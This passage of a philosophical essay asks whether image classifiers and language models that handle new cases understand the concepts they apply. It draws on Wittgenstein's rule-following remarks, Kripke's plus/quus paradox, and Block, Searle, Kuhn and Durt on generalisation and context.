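# Whether a learned system that handles new cases understands the concepts it applies

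## The question and the systems it concerns

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label for the kind of thing in it. Suppose someone photographs a bowl of strawberries this morning and gives the picture to a classifier whose training ended last year. The program returns "class 949", the number for strawberries in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to train many classifiers. The label is right, and the program cannot have found it by matching the picture to a stored copy, because the picture did not exist when training ended. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) ask in *Machine understanding* what, if anything, a classifier like this one understands.

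A person who understands the word "strawberry" can usually do more than label pictures with it. She expects strawberries to be edible, and she does not count the plastic one in a shop window. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, similarly argue that face-recognition software does not understand that faces are parts of bodies, or what role expressions play in social interaction. They write that AI researchers generally agreed on this kind of limitation until language models that produce fluent text ended the consensus. They cite a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, in which 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some nontrivial sense, and 49% disagreed.

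It is harder to say which of these extras understanding requires. A small child who has never seen a strawberry plant may still have the concept of a strawberry, so some of what adults know about strawberries must be further information rather than part of the concept. The dispute is over which knowledge the concept requires, and whether a program that only labels pictures has it.

### Concepts and their extensions

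A concept is what a thinker uses to sort things into kinds, such as red, tank or sum. Its extension is everything it correctly applies to. The extension of the concept of a strawberry is every strawberry, past, present and future, including those nobody will ever pick. To apply a concept is to use it to classify a particular case, name it, draw an inference about it or act on it.

This wording deliberately leaves open what sort of thing a concept is. Shea (2024) reports in *Concepts* that cognitive scientists now usually take concepts to be mental representations, which are physical items inside the thinker that refer to things in the world, rather than abilities. That may well be correct for people. But using it as a definition would prejudge the case of machines, because it is disputed whether understanding consists in having the right items inside.

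Psychologists have proposed several accounts of how people decide what falls under a concept. The oldest is that people apply a definition, as when they count someone a bachelor because he is an unmarried, eligible, male human. But very few concepts have a satisfactory definition. Eleanor Rosch proposed that people use a prototype, a set of features that members typically have. A penguin has enough of these features to count as a bird even though it cannot fly. On another account, people compare the new case with a few remembered examples, such as a metal spoon and a wooden one. People also use theories about what makes a thing what it is. For example, children reliably say that an animal born a skunk is still a skunk after it has come to look and behave like a cat. Shea concludes that people use all of these methods, and different ones at different times.

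None of this determines what a concept correctly applies to. If someone believes that arthritis can occur in the muscles, his concept still refers to inflammation of the joints, which is why he is wrong about arthritis rather than right about some other disease. The things a thinker puts under a concept can therefore differ from the things that belong there, and otherwise nobody could misapply a concept. For the classifier, the first set is the photographs it labels 949 and the second is the photographs of strawberries. A test measures how far the two overlap.

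### How three kinds of system come to apply a concept

In symbolic AI, programmers write explicit rules for manipulating explicit symbols. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, from the 1960s, imitated a psychiatrist in this way. The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes how the program looks for key words and ranks them, with "father" above "everybody". If a user types that her father is afraid of everybody, it prints one of its "father" responses, asking what else comes to mind when she thinks of him. Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote a more ambitious program that answers questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program prints the answer a person would give, although the story never states it, because the programmers have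 supplied general information about restaurants.

Nobody writes rules of this kind for an image classifier. It is a neural network, a system of simple units in layers, joined by connections that each carry a number called a weight. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give a plain account of the mechanism. A unit with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ multiplies each input by the weight on its connection, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function $f$, so that its output is

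$$f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n).$$

That output becomes an input to units in the next layer. In a classifier the first layer receives the picture as a list of numbers, the last layer yields a score for each class, and the program reports the class with the highest score. Everything then depends on the weights, and training sets them:

1. Run a photograph through the network, one to which a person has already given a label.
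2. Use a formula, the loss function, to measure how far the output is from that label.
3. Change the weights slightly, in the direction that reduces the loss.
4. Repeat, over millions of examples.

A language model is also a neural network, and the same procedure trains it, but the examples are stretches of text and the task is to predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The network computes

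$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \dots, \text{token}_{i-1}),$$

the probability of each possible next token given the ones before it. After "To be or not to", a well-trained model puts most of the probability on "be". To write a passage it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and predicts again. Developers then train the model further on sample conversations and on human rankings of its answers, which turns a device for continuing text into one that responds to questions. During the first stage nobody tells the network which things are strawberries. If it applies the concept, for instance by inferring in answer to a question that a strawberry will bruise when dropped, it does so on the strength of how people have written about strawberries.

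Generalisation means extending a learned response to cases that were not among the training examples. To measure it, developers hold back some of their labelled examples, train the network on the rest and score it on the part they held back. A held-out photograph is new to the network but comes from the same pool as the training photographs. The range and frequency of cases in that pool is the training distribution, and cases unlike them are out of distribution. A network can score well on held-out cases but do badly on out-of-distribution ones. Chen and colleagues mention classifiers that mislabel familiar objects seen from unusual angles, and they observe that researchers often treat such a failure as a failure of understanding.

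Held-out tests also fail to expose a misleading regularity that runs through the whole collection, because the held-out part contains it too. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of BERT, an early language model, on a test of reasoning about arguments in which each item asks which of two statements fits an argument. BERT came close to human performance. A research group then found that words such as "not" in the statements helped to predict the right choice, and when researchers altered the items to remove that cue, BERT's score fell to roughly chance. Millière and Buckner describe a sceptical position that extends this worry to today's much larger models, according to which they do well on cases sufficiently similar to their training examples but are unreliable beyond them. A large part of the problem is deciding how similar is sufficient, and when a model's training text covers much of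 what people have written, few cases are clearly outside it.

### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP holds a finite table of observations: so far in one second, so far in two. EQUATION holds no observations. It computes

$$d = 0.5\,g\,t^2,$$

where $d$ is the distance, $t$ the time and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared, which gives 4.9 metres after one second and 19.6 after two. The formula ignores air resistance. LOOK-UP's entries come from actual falls through air, so where it has an entry it can be the more accurate of the two. On a certain test LOOK-UP gets 83% of the inputs right and EQUATION 76%.

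Two imaginary scientists disagree about which program understands falling objects better. Dr Benchmark thinks understanding consists at least partly in performing well on the test, and chooses LOOK-UP. Dr Decode thinks performance is only indirect evidence of understanding, and chooses EQUATION because it contains the relation between time and distance, while LOOK-UP contains some of that relation's results. They have the same facts but disagree about how a good score relates to understanding, so more test items of the same sort would not settle the disagreement.

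The two systems differ when the test uses a time missing from the table. Asked for the distance after 2.5 seconds, EQUATION returns 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP returns nothing. So someone who equates understanding with performance can also prefer EQUATION, as long as performance includes new cases. The two scientists would then prefer the same system for different reasons. That difference matters if someone enlarges the table. An engineer could add an entry for 2.5 seconds, then one for every hundredth of a second, and continue until LOOK-UP passed every test that anyone thought to set.

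Block's best-known thought experiment does this for conversation. Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour of typing, so programmers with unlimited time could list every one in which one party's replies are all sensible. The machine finds a listed conversation that begins the way the present one has gone and prints its next line. It can reply sensibly to anything, but Block credits it with only "the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers thought of every reply beforehand. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. The machine is in any case a poor description of language models. Millière and Buckner note that these models memorise some passages word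 for word, but their capacity to memorise is limited, and they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data.

The philosopher John Searle, in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), drew a stronger conclusion from his Chinese Room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room and follows English rules for matching Chinese characters by shape. His written answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle infers that running a program is never by itself enough for understanding. This would count against EQUATION as much as LOOK-UP, whereas Block allows that a machine with general methods of learning and problem solving could be intelligent. The obvious reply to Searle is that the man is only part of a system, and the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work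 in his head and still understand nothing. If his opponents then say that a subsystem inside the man understands, Searle objects that their only evidence is the correct answers, and whether correct answers are enough is the question in dispute. That objection is fair, but it does not show that the subsystem lacks understanding. The man's ignorance is evidence against understanding and the quality of the answers is evidence for it, so deciding between them requires an account of what understanding is.

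Chen and colleagues sort the available accounts into two core kinds and two requirements that can be added to either. The strawberry classifier shows how they differ. On a model-based account, understanding consists in having certain internal representations or procedures, so an investigator would examine what inside the network corresponds to class 949. On an ability-based account, understanding consists in performing successfully across a range of cases, so an investigator would examine which pictures the network puts in the class. A history requirement adds that the model or ability must have come about through the right connection with its subject. Here, that means the training pictures were of strawberries and the people who labelled them meant strawberries. An experience requirement adds that some understanding depends on having felt or sensed something, as tasting a strawberry might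 deepen a person's grasp of what one is.

Under the requirement about history, LOOK-UP might earn some credit for understanding real falls if its entries are measurements of them, because its connection with those falls would be excellent. It would hardly earn credit for understanding gravity. The core accounts can also be combined. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, requires both an internal model that tracks real regularities and reliable prediction, and argues that present-day networks often have both.

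### Four views and four questions

Four views of what it takes to grasp a concept have shaped the argument. One view, which goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on teaching by examples, is that someone who has learned a concept from examples shows that she understands it by applying it correctly to new cases. Other philosophers think correct responses are not enough, and that a thinker must also treat some applications as right and others as wrong. Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised both symbolic programs and neural networks, took understanding to be the skill of a creature with a body. Much work in cognitive science explains understanding in terms of internal representations. Mitchell and Krakauer, for example, hold that human understanding rests on concepts, by which they mean mental models of how things cause one another.

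These views give different answers to four questions on which there is now some evidence. The first is whether a network that adds correctly has learned addition or a different procedure that has matched addition on the sums tried so far. This matters to anyone who judges understanding by internal representations, but to someone who judges only by how the network handles further cases, it doesn't matter until the two procedures give different sums. The second is what a system's misapplications of a concept show about the concept behind its right answers. People misapply concepts they grasp, so at least some mistakes must be compatible with understanding. The third is whether a system can recognise its own misapplications, as it must if understanding includes treating them as mistakes. The fourth is whether applying concepts to new cases as people do, which depends on finding the same things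 similar, requires a body like theirs.

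## Understanding as going on correctly from examples

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein asks what the activities we call games have in common. Chess has a winner and a loser, but someone playing patience has no opponent, and a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it neither wins nor loses. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is fun but doesn't take the skill that tennis does. In paragraph 66, Wittgenstein finds that common features appear and disappear as he moves from one game to another, and that none belongs to every game. In paragraph 67, he calls these overlapping similarities family resemblances, because some relatives share the same build, others the same eyes or walk. He compares such a concept to a thread, which is strong because many fibres overlap, even if none runs through its whole length.

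Someone who wanted to explain the word would therefore describe a few games and add that we call these, and things like them, "games". Wittgenstein thinks the speaker has no unspoken definition behind these examples. A speaker who had one should recognise it when someone else stated it, and Wittgenstein thinks he would not. He writes in paragraph 76 that if somebody drew a sharp boundary around games, he could not accept it as the one he had always wanted to draw, because he did not want to draw one at all. The new concept would be akin to his, as a picture made of sharply outlined patches is akin to a blurred one. He writes in paragraph 75 that his knowledge of what a game is is "completely expressed in the explanations that I could give". He can describe various games, show how to make up others by analogy, and say what he would hardly count as one.

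A definition would not protect the learner from misunderstanding either. Suppose I explain that by "Moses" I mean the man who led the Israelites out of Egypt. You can ask what I mean by "Egypt" and "Israelites", and then ask the same about the words in my answers. No explanation can exclude every conceivable misunderstanding. Wittgenstein holds in paragraph 87 that an explanation only has to prevent the misunderstandings that would occur without it, and even "Stand roughly here" can do that.

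In a note beside paragraph 70 of the Philosophical Investigations, Wittgenstein imagines that someone asks him to show the children a game. Wittgenstein teaches them to gamble with dice, and the person says he didn't mean that sort of game. The person is right to complain, even if he hadn't thought of dice when he asked, and he shows what he meant by rejecting them. So grasping a concept includes rejecting some cases, and a person can do this without having considered them beforehand.

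Wittgenstein argues in paragraph 210 that the pupil does not have to guess what the teacher means by his examples, because the teacher has no better explanation that he keeps to himself. If the pupil hesitates between two ways of taking the examples, he can ask, and the teacher can tell him. The teacher also does more than display examples. When he teaches a child to continue an ornamental pattern in paragraph 208, he draws some of it, the child draws some after him, and he encourages the child or holds him back. Wittgenstein distinguishes this sort of teaching, which points beyond its examples, from teaching that applies only to the examples given, as when a child learns the names of the months and has nothing further to go on to.

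### The pupil and the number series

In paragraph 143 a teacher tries to get a pupil to write down the natural numbers by writing out the digits and having him copy them, perhaps guiding his hand at first. Whether the teaching succeeds then depends on how the pupil goes on by himself. He may write the digits in random order, and then the teaching stops. He may get the order mostly right but slip occasionally, which differs from writing at random only in how often he goes wrong. Or he may make a systematic mistake, such as copying every other number, or turning 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 into 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4. In this last case we are almost tempted to say that he has understood wrongly.

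A pupil who swaps neighbouring digits has learned something from the lesson, and the teacher can predict his next pair. She can try to break the habit, or accept his series and teach him the ordinary one as a variation on it. A pupil who writes at random gives her no pattern to correct or build on. But Wittgenstein adds that no sharp line divides random mistakes from systematic ones, and a few errors in a short exercise will often fit either description.

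Wittgenstein sets no limit in paragraph 145 on how far the pupil must continue the series before we say that he understands it, though getting it right once in a hundred attempts would not be enough. An objector replies in paragraph 146 that writing down numbers, however many, is only applying one's understanding, which must itself be a state that produces the correct numbers, such as having the formula in mind. Wittgenstein answers that people can apply a formula in more than one way, so we would still have to see how this pupil applies it. His applications remain a criterion of his understanding, meaning one of the things we go by in saying that he understands. A confident look is at most a symptom, something that tends to accompany understanding but may be missing or misleading.

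Paragraph 151 tests the idea of an inner state on a case where understanding seems to arrive in a moment. One person writes the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while another watches, and the second suddenly says that he can go on. He may have been trying out formulas and hit on

$$a_n = n^2 + n - 1,$$

which gives 1 for $n = 1$, 5 for $n = 2$, and so on. Perhaps he noticed instead that the differences are 4, 6, 8, 10. Perhaps he simply recognised the series, or said nothing and wrote 41. No one of these events has to occur whenever a person understands the series. Nor is any of them enough, since the formula could come into the head of someone who had no idea what to do with it.

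Understanding also lasts in a different way from an inner event. We can say when a headache began and eased, but it would be odd to ask someone when she stopped understanding the word "strawberry" last night and when she started again, even though she was asleep for some hours. Understanding resembles being able to swim in this respect. Wittgenstein writes in paragraph 150 that the use of "knows" is closely related to that of "can", and that we also speak of understanding when someone has mastered a technique.

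An ability presumably has some physical basis, and Wittgenstein does not deny that the pupil's brain has changed. He argues in paragraph 149 that if understanding were a state of the brain, we would need a way to recognise that state from the brain's structure, apart from what the pupil does. Teachers have never had such a way, but researchers may one day have one for neural networks, which are far easier to examine internally than pupils are. They would first have to establish which networks understand addition, and they could only begin by looking at how those networks add.

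### The reading machine

In paragraphs 156 to 171, Wittgenstein applies the same treatment to reading, by which he means only turning print into speech, whether or not the reader understands it. A practised reader and a beginner may say the same word aloud, though the beginner may have guessed it or known the passage by heart. Wittgenstein questions the natural thought that the practised reader must also be doing something extra inside. In paragraph 157 he imagines people trained for use as reading machines. Early on, one pupil happens to make roughly the right sound for a word, and his teacher calls it an accident. The pupil then gets the following words right as well, and after a while the teacher says that he can read. Wittgenstein says it makes no sense here to ask whether the pupil was already reading when he made that first sound, because the change was in how he behaved over a stretch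 of words, and no single word in it was the first he read.

For an actual machine, such as one that works like a player piano, we could answer the question by saying that it read its first word after somebody connected certain wires. In the case of the living reading machine, the teacher used "reading" for a way of responding to print, not for a connection of wires, and he could tell when the pupil had acquired it while knowing nothing about the mechanism.

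Wittgenstein considers whether reading consists in deriving the sounds from the letters. A pupil who uses a table to turn printed letters into handwritten ones is plainly deriving. In paragraph 163, the pupil writes the next letter of the alphabet each time, b for A and c for B, and we can still call this deriving by an unusual rule. Then the pupil starts to vary the rule as he goes, and there is no definite point at which deriving gives way to writing at random. Wittgenstein compares looking for the essence of deriving to looking for the real artichoke by pulling off its leaves.

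Memorised performance still does not count as reading. The boy who knows the page by heart fails when the teacher turns to another page, much as LOOK-UP, the table of falling distances, fails when given a time of 2.5 seconds. Block's machine is a harder case because it stores a reply for every possible conversation. If Wittgenstein's account excludes it, the reason must be something other than failure on further questions of the same kind.

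### Swans, geese and ducks

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn, in *Second Thoughts on Paradigms* (1974), describes a lesson taught only by naming examples. Johnny, a small boy who already knows what birds are, is walking through a zoo with his father. His father points to a swan and names it. Soon Johnny points to another bird and calls it a swan, and his father tells him that it is a goose. Johnny gets the next swan right, then mistakes a duck for a goose, and his father corrects him again. After a few more birds, Johnny can sort swans, geese and ducks as well as his father can.

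Nobody told Johnny a rule, such as that swans have longer necks than geese, and Kuhn does not think Johnny must have worked one out himself. The afternoon changed which birds look alike to him. He now uses learned similarities and differences to apply three names, and in learning them he also learned something about what birds there are.

Physics students learn in much the same way, according to Kuhn. They can all recite Newton's law $f = ma$, but they have to write it differently for different problems. For a falling body it becomes

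$$mg = m\,\frac{d^2s}{dt^2},$$

and for a pendulum $mg\sin\theta = -m\,d^2s/dt^2$. A textbook contains very few rules for deciding which version a new problem needs. It contains worked problems, and students who have done enough of them can often agree about a problem that none of them has met.

Kuhn distrusts rules that a philosopher might write to fit everything physicists have done, because several sets of rules would fit. Ohm's law states that the current through a conductor equals the voltage divided by the resistance, $I = V/R$. If the philosopher defines resistance as voltage divided by current, the law is true by definition. If he defines it as whatever physicists measure with a Wheatstone bridge, a circuit built for the purpose, the law could turn out to be false. Both rules may fit every past experiment. But suppose someone applies a higher voltage than anyone has used before, and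 the ratio of voltage to current changes. Under the first rule, the resistance has changed. Under the second, Ohm's law fails at high voltages. So a rule can match everything people have done and still not be the rule they were following. Saul Kripke later drew a paradox about addition from this gap. Kuhn grants that his argument doesn't prove that no adequate rules exist.

Kuhn also thought that a computer could model Johnny's lesson, and wrote that he was in the early stages of trying this. His program would represent each stimulus as a point in a space where nearby points count as similar. Given which stimuli belong together and which belong apart, it could find on its own an arrangement that put each kind in a separate cluster. This would work only if the stimuli could form clusters and someone first specified which belonged together, because Johnny learned the categories of swans, geese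 and ducks from his father rather than discovering them himself. An image classifier gets the same kind of information from labelled photographs, but it needs many more examples than Johnny did.

### A machine in the pupil's place

Suppose developers train a system on examples, and it then applies the word "game" as we do, even to games invented after its training ended. It does not apply the word to a war, although wars have sides, tactics and winners. When someone asks for a game to play with small children, it does not suggest gambling with dice. A language model can also give the explanations that paragraph 75 mentions: it can describe games, make up new ones on the same pattern, and say what it would hardly include. If a pupil did all this reliably, we would say, without first looking inside his head, that he knew what a game was. Neither the machine nor the pupil has a definition of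 a game to consult, and perhaps neither has had a flash of insight. Anyone who refuses to say that the machine understands has to name some other difference between it and the pupil and explain why it matters.

A network's training is also comparable to a child's. Valeri (2025), in *Bring Me an Apple!*, points out that Wittgenstein's word for a child's first instruction in language, *Abrichtung*, is the ordinary German word for training animals. This instruction uses example, reward and punishment, because a child who can't yet talk couldn't follow an explanation. Adjusting a network's weights after each wrong label is at least similar. But Valeri stresses that training doesn't account for everything the pupil learns. Of two people with the same training, one may respond to the order to bring an apple by bringing it and the other by eating it. Training relies on reactions that human beings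 already share, and a network may start from quite different ones.

Many writers have thought that Wittgenstein's later philosophy suits artificial intelligence. Penco (2024) surveys them in *Wittgenstein, Contexts, and Artificial Intelligence* and mostly agrees. In 1974 the AI researcher Marvin Minsky used family resemblance to introduce frames, which are stored descriptions of typical situations with default assumptions that a program can drop. For example, a chair has four legs by default, and the program drops that default when it is given a chair with three. Minsky's proposal belongs to symbolic AI, in which somebody has to write the frames. Neural networks don't need handwritten frames, so they are closer to Wittgenstein's picture. *Language Models and the Private Language Argument* (2025) argues that connectionism, the approach that models the mind with neural networks, can better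 capture how a word's meaning depends on its context.

This affinity is real, but it concerns how a system might store a concept without a definition, and a network can do that and still store the wrong concept. In its test of arguments, BERT relied on words such as "not", like a pupil whose systematic mistake happens to give the right answer to every exercise in the book. Altering the test items exposed this reliance, and by Wittgenstein's criterion BERT then no longer counted as having grasped what makes a reason fit an argument. Later cases could still show that a machine that had passed such a test had not grasped the concept, just as they could for a pupil.

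### Context and co-text

The case for machines has so far left out a condition in Wittgenstein's account. When the formula occurs to someone and he says "Now I know how to go on", the circumstances in which it occurs to him justify what he says (paragraphs 154 and 155). For instance, he has learned algebra and has used formulas before. If he had merely overheard the words, saying them would not show that he understood the series. The teacher takes most of these circumstances for granted. Her pupil is a child who will count his change, argue about whose turn it is and want to know how many days are left until his birthday, and continuing a series is evidence of understanding in a creature with that sort of life.

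In paragraph 281, Wittgenstein restricts talk of sensation and consciousness to living human beings and what behaves like them. In paragraph 360, he similarly writes that we say "only of a human being and what is like one that it ...", though he immediately adds that we also say it of dolls and spirits. Penco reports that the philosopher Gerard Casey reconstructs this as an argument: we may say that a thing thinks only if it is sufficiently like a human being; machines are not sufficiently like human beings; so we may not say that machines think. To rule machines out for good, the second premise would have to state that they can never be sufficiently like us, and Casey doubts that anyone can know this in advance. Without that stronger premise, the argument applies only to the machines of a particular time, and it depends on how much likeness is sufficient.

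In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, the philosopher Christoph Durt gives a more definite account of what language models lack. He uses "co-text" for the text around a word, whether in the same passage or in a whole collection of texts. Context includes co-text, the situation in which someone speaks, what the people there are doing and want, and the world they share. "This is a very insightful paper" may be praise or sarcasm, and a reader often can't tell which from the words alone. A language model calculates relations between pieces of text, so it has co-text but, on Durt's view, no other context.

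Durt is responding to an argument by the computer scientist Christopher Manning about the shehnai, an Indian wind instrument. Someone who has never seen or heard a shehnai learns part of what the word means when told that it is like a traditional Indian oboe. Manning concludes that grasping meaning consists in grasping connections between words, and that language models therefore learn meanings. Durt replies that the description helps only because the listener knows what India and oboes are. A person who knew how "shehnai" is related to every other word, but understood none of them, would be like Searle's man with the Chinese characters. A child, by contrast, can often learn "cat" from one example, because the furry animal was already part of her world and she was already used to people drawing her attention to things.

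Durt thinks connecting the model to cameras and motors would not help, since the camera would only supply more data for the model to relate to other data. That seems too quick, because a brain also receives only signals that it relates to other signals, and by the same reasoning brains would have no context either. The natural reply is that people understand, not their brains. But then a person should be compared with the whole machine, including its camera, its motors and what it does among people, and the fact that the network inside only transforms numbers no longer decides the question. An argument that did rest on inner workings would fit poorly with Wittgenstein, who argued at length that we don't judge the pupil by what goes on inside him.

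The objection from circumstances still holds after this reply, but in a weaker form. It now concerns the part a machine plays in people's lives, which can change. Penco cites the philosopher Otto Neumaier's 1986 suggestion that by dealing with robots we may bring them into our form of life, the shared background of activities in which words have their use. Being useful is not enough for this. Schools and shops have used pocket calculators for decades, but few people would say that a calculator understands sums.

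In *From Calculus to Language Game* (2018), Durt suggested that taking a fuller part in conversation would require what he called creative rule-following. People apply fixed rules rigidly in some activities, but in ordinary conversation they also bend and extend the rules, and others usually understand what they mean. Durt thought this was an enormous challenge for machines, though he did not claim it was impossible. Language models have since become much better at such exchanges, and he accepts in a later paper that they make up remarkably well for the context they lack. His explanation is that people wrote the training texts in the course of living, so the patterns of co-text (the surrounding words) carry a great deal of the context. That explains why a model can answer so many questions about strawberries without having been near one. It is also a reason for caution about anything the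 writers left out because every reader would know it.

### Whether "understands" has a single use

Perhaps "understands" is itself a family-resemblance concept, like "game". Vázquez Hernández (2020) argues this for "learning" in *Wittgenstein and the Concept of Learning in Artificial Intelligence*. A child learns colours from a teacher, a self-taught composer learns without one, and a program learns to fit a line to data. He thinks these uses overlap enough to belong to one such concept, and that we can say a machine learns without implying that it has a mind.

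Stokhof (2025), in *On Travelling Concepts*, makes a related proposal about understanding, which he takes to be an ability. He calls it a travelling concept, one that changes somewhat as we carry it from one practice to another. He distinguishes travelling concepts from Wittgenstein's family concepts because the differences between their uses come from the different purposes of the practices. A schoolgirl and an engineer may both understand calculus, but we expect different things of them. We also say that someone understands something partly, or well for a four-year-old. Stokhof therefore declines to give a yes-or-no answer to whether language models understand.

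Stokhof explains how the word "understand" differs when we apply it to chatbots. In people, we take a correct verbal answer as a sign of other abilities. Someone who says that Amsterdam is in the Netherlands, but can't find either on a map, does not know where Amsterdam is. Chatbots have no such bodily abilities behind their words, so Stokhof thinks that anyone who credits them with understanding language has separated the verbal part of the concept from the bodily part. Machines that act as well as talk might reunite the two parts, depending on how their actions compare with ours. The present meaning of the word doesn't settle this beforehand. If such machines come to take part in practices that matter to us, we will probably start to say that they understand, and in that sense the decision is partly ours.

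Stokhof insists that not just any decision about the word "understand" will do, since our bodies, our needs and the physical world limit which practices can work. He doesn't give a test for telling when people have extended the word for good reasons and when they have merely been fooled by a fluent machine, as some of ELIZA's users were in the 1960s. The lack of a test matters because we use the word to make predictions. A teacher who says that a pupil understands addition has seen a few dozen sums and is predicting thousands, which she can do because she knows a good deal about how children who get those sums right go on. Agreeing to say the same of a machine would not make the prediction safe. We would still have to find out how the machine adds longer numbers than it has encountered before, and whether its mistakes are the kind a child could make.

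## Understanding as treating some applications as right and others as wrong

A pupil can answer correctly for a long time without having learned what his teacher meant to teach. In paragraph 185 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein's pupil has learned to write out series such as "+2" and has passed tests on numbers up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to continue past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher objects, but the pupil doesn't see the problem and says he went on in the same way. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil may naturally understand the order to add 2 as we would understand an order to add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000 and so on.

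Up to 1000, everything the pupil wrote fitted the rule of adding two, so he acted in accord with it. But he was not following the rule, since following a rule means acting because of what it requires. A falling stone is likewise in accord with $d = 0.5\,g\,t^2$ without following it. If a stone took longer to fall than the formula predicts, we would look for air resistance rather than think the stone had made a mistake. Many philosophers hold that someone who grasps a concept must, unlike the stone, treat some of her applications of it as right and others as wrong. On their view, a classifier could label every strawberry correctly and still lack the concept of a strawberry.

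In paragraph 198, Wittgenstein rejects the view that following a rule means having the right interpretation of it in mind. He uses the example of a signpost. A traveller could take it to point the other way, and if we added a note explaining how to read signposts, he could misread the note. Child (2024), in *Following According to a Rule Is FUNDAMENTAL to Our Language-Game*, takes the lesson to be that the signpost does show the traveller where to go, but not by way of an interpretation. In paragraph 201, Wittgenstein states the paradox that if every rule needed an interpretation, any action could be made to fit any rule, and there would be no difference between obeying and disobeying. He concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, which we show in what we call following the rule and going against it.

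Following a rule also can't consist in feeling that one is following it. In paragraph 258, Wittgenstein imagines someone who keeps a diary of a private sensation and writes "S" on each day it occurs. The diarist can check an entry only against his impression that this is the same sensation again, so whatever seems right to him will be right. Wittgenstein concludes that we can't talk about "right" here. He makes the same point generally in paragraph 202, where he says that following a rule is a practice and that thinking one is following a rule is not the same as following it.

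Philosophers disagree about whether ordinary speech involves following rules. Child reports that Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss think the later Wittgenstein drew only an analogy between meaning and rules, and that he thought use, rather than rules, determines meaning. Child replies that meaning can depend on both. Chess is the game it is because of its rules, but it has those rules because people play it that way. The disagreement matters less here than it may seem, because the analogy includes the idea that, given what a word means, some applications of it are correct and others are not.

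### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) asks what could make an application correct. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* sets out the argument in detail. Suppose that you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone now asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic tells you that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" you have always meant a different function, which he calls quus:

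$$
x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57, \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}
$$

All your earlier answers fit both functions. The sceptic accepts that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125, but disputes that you were asked for a sum, given what you used to mean by "plus". He challenges you to cite a fact about yourself that made it true that you meant addition. He lets you assume that your memory is perfect, and he will accept any sort of fact, whether about your behaviour or your mind. If nothing about you settled what you meant yesterday, then nothing settles what you mean today, since the sceptic could ask the same question tomorrow about what you mean today. So he is arguing that nobody ever means anything by a word, which is much worse than our being unable to know what we mean.

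You might reply that you learned a method for adding two numbers, which is to count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the whole heap. But the sceptic can suggest that by "count" you meant "quount", which agrees with counting for small heaps and gives 5 for the heap you would need now. Any further instruction you cite will contain words that he can reinterpret, just as the traveller could misread the note about signposts.

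A better reply is that you meant addition because you were disposed to give sums. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, and a thing can have one without ever showing it. For example, a glass can be fragile and never break. So even if nobody had ever asked you for 68 + 57, you could still have been disposed to say 125. Kripke has three objections to this reply.

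One problem is that our dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so you have no disposition to add them. Your dispositions therefore fit both addition and a function that matches it for every pair of numbers you could handle and gives 5 for the rest. A defender can answer that a disposition is always a disposition to do something under suitable conditions. Ginsborg (2011), in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, gives the example of salt, which is disposed to dissolve in water even though it won't dissolve in water already saturated with salt. On this reply, you would give the sum if you had a large enough brain and a long enough life. Kripke says we have no idea what a person with such a brain would do, and that she might go mad. If we add that she would carry out her intentions about "plus", we have assumed what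 we set out to explain. The defender needs conditions that exclude madness without mentioning what she means, and nobody has found an easy way to state them.

People are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone might regularly answer 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. We would like to say that he means addition and gets it wrong. But if he means whatever function his answers fit, then he means some other function and makes no mistakes.

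Kripke thinks his last objection is the deepest. Meaning concerns what you should say, not just what you are disposed to say. Salt that fails to dissolve has not made a mistake. So even if your dispositions matched addition perfectly, they would not explain why 125 is the correct answer for you to give, rather than just the likely one.

One could say that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic state of mind that can't be explained in other terms. Kripke calls this desperate because it leaves mysterious how a state of a finite mind could settle the answers to infinitely many sums. Several philosophers, including John McDowell, have replied that he gives no good reason why facts about meaning must be explicable in other terms. They may be right, but we would still need to know what counts as evidence that a network is in this state.

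### What counts as a malfunction

In a long footnote to his book and in a 1984 lecture, Kripke argued that a calculator does not escape the problem just because it contains an adding mechanism that anyone can inspect. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016) reconstructs the lecture. Kripke was arguing against the theory that mental states are like the states of a program, so that a person who multiplies in her head is running a multiplication program on her brain.

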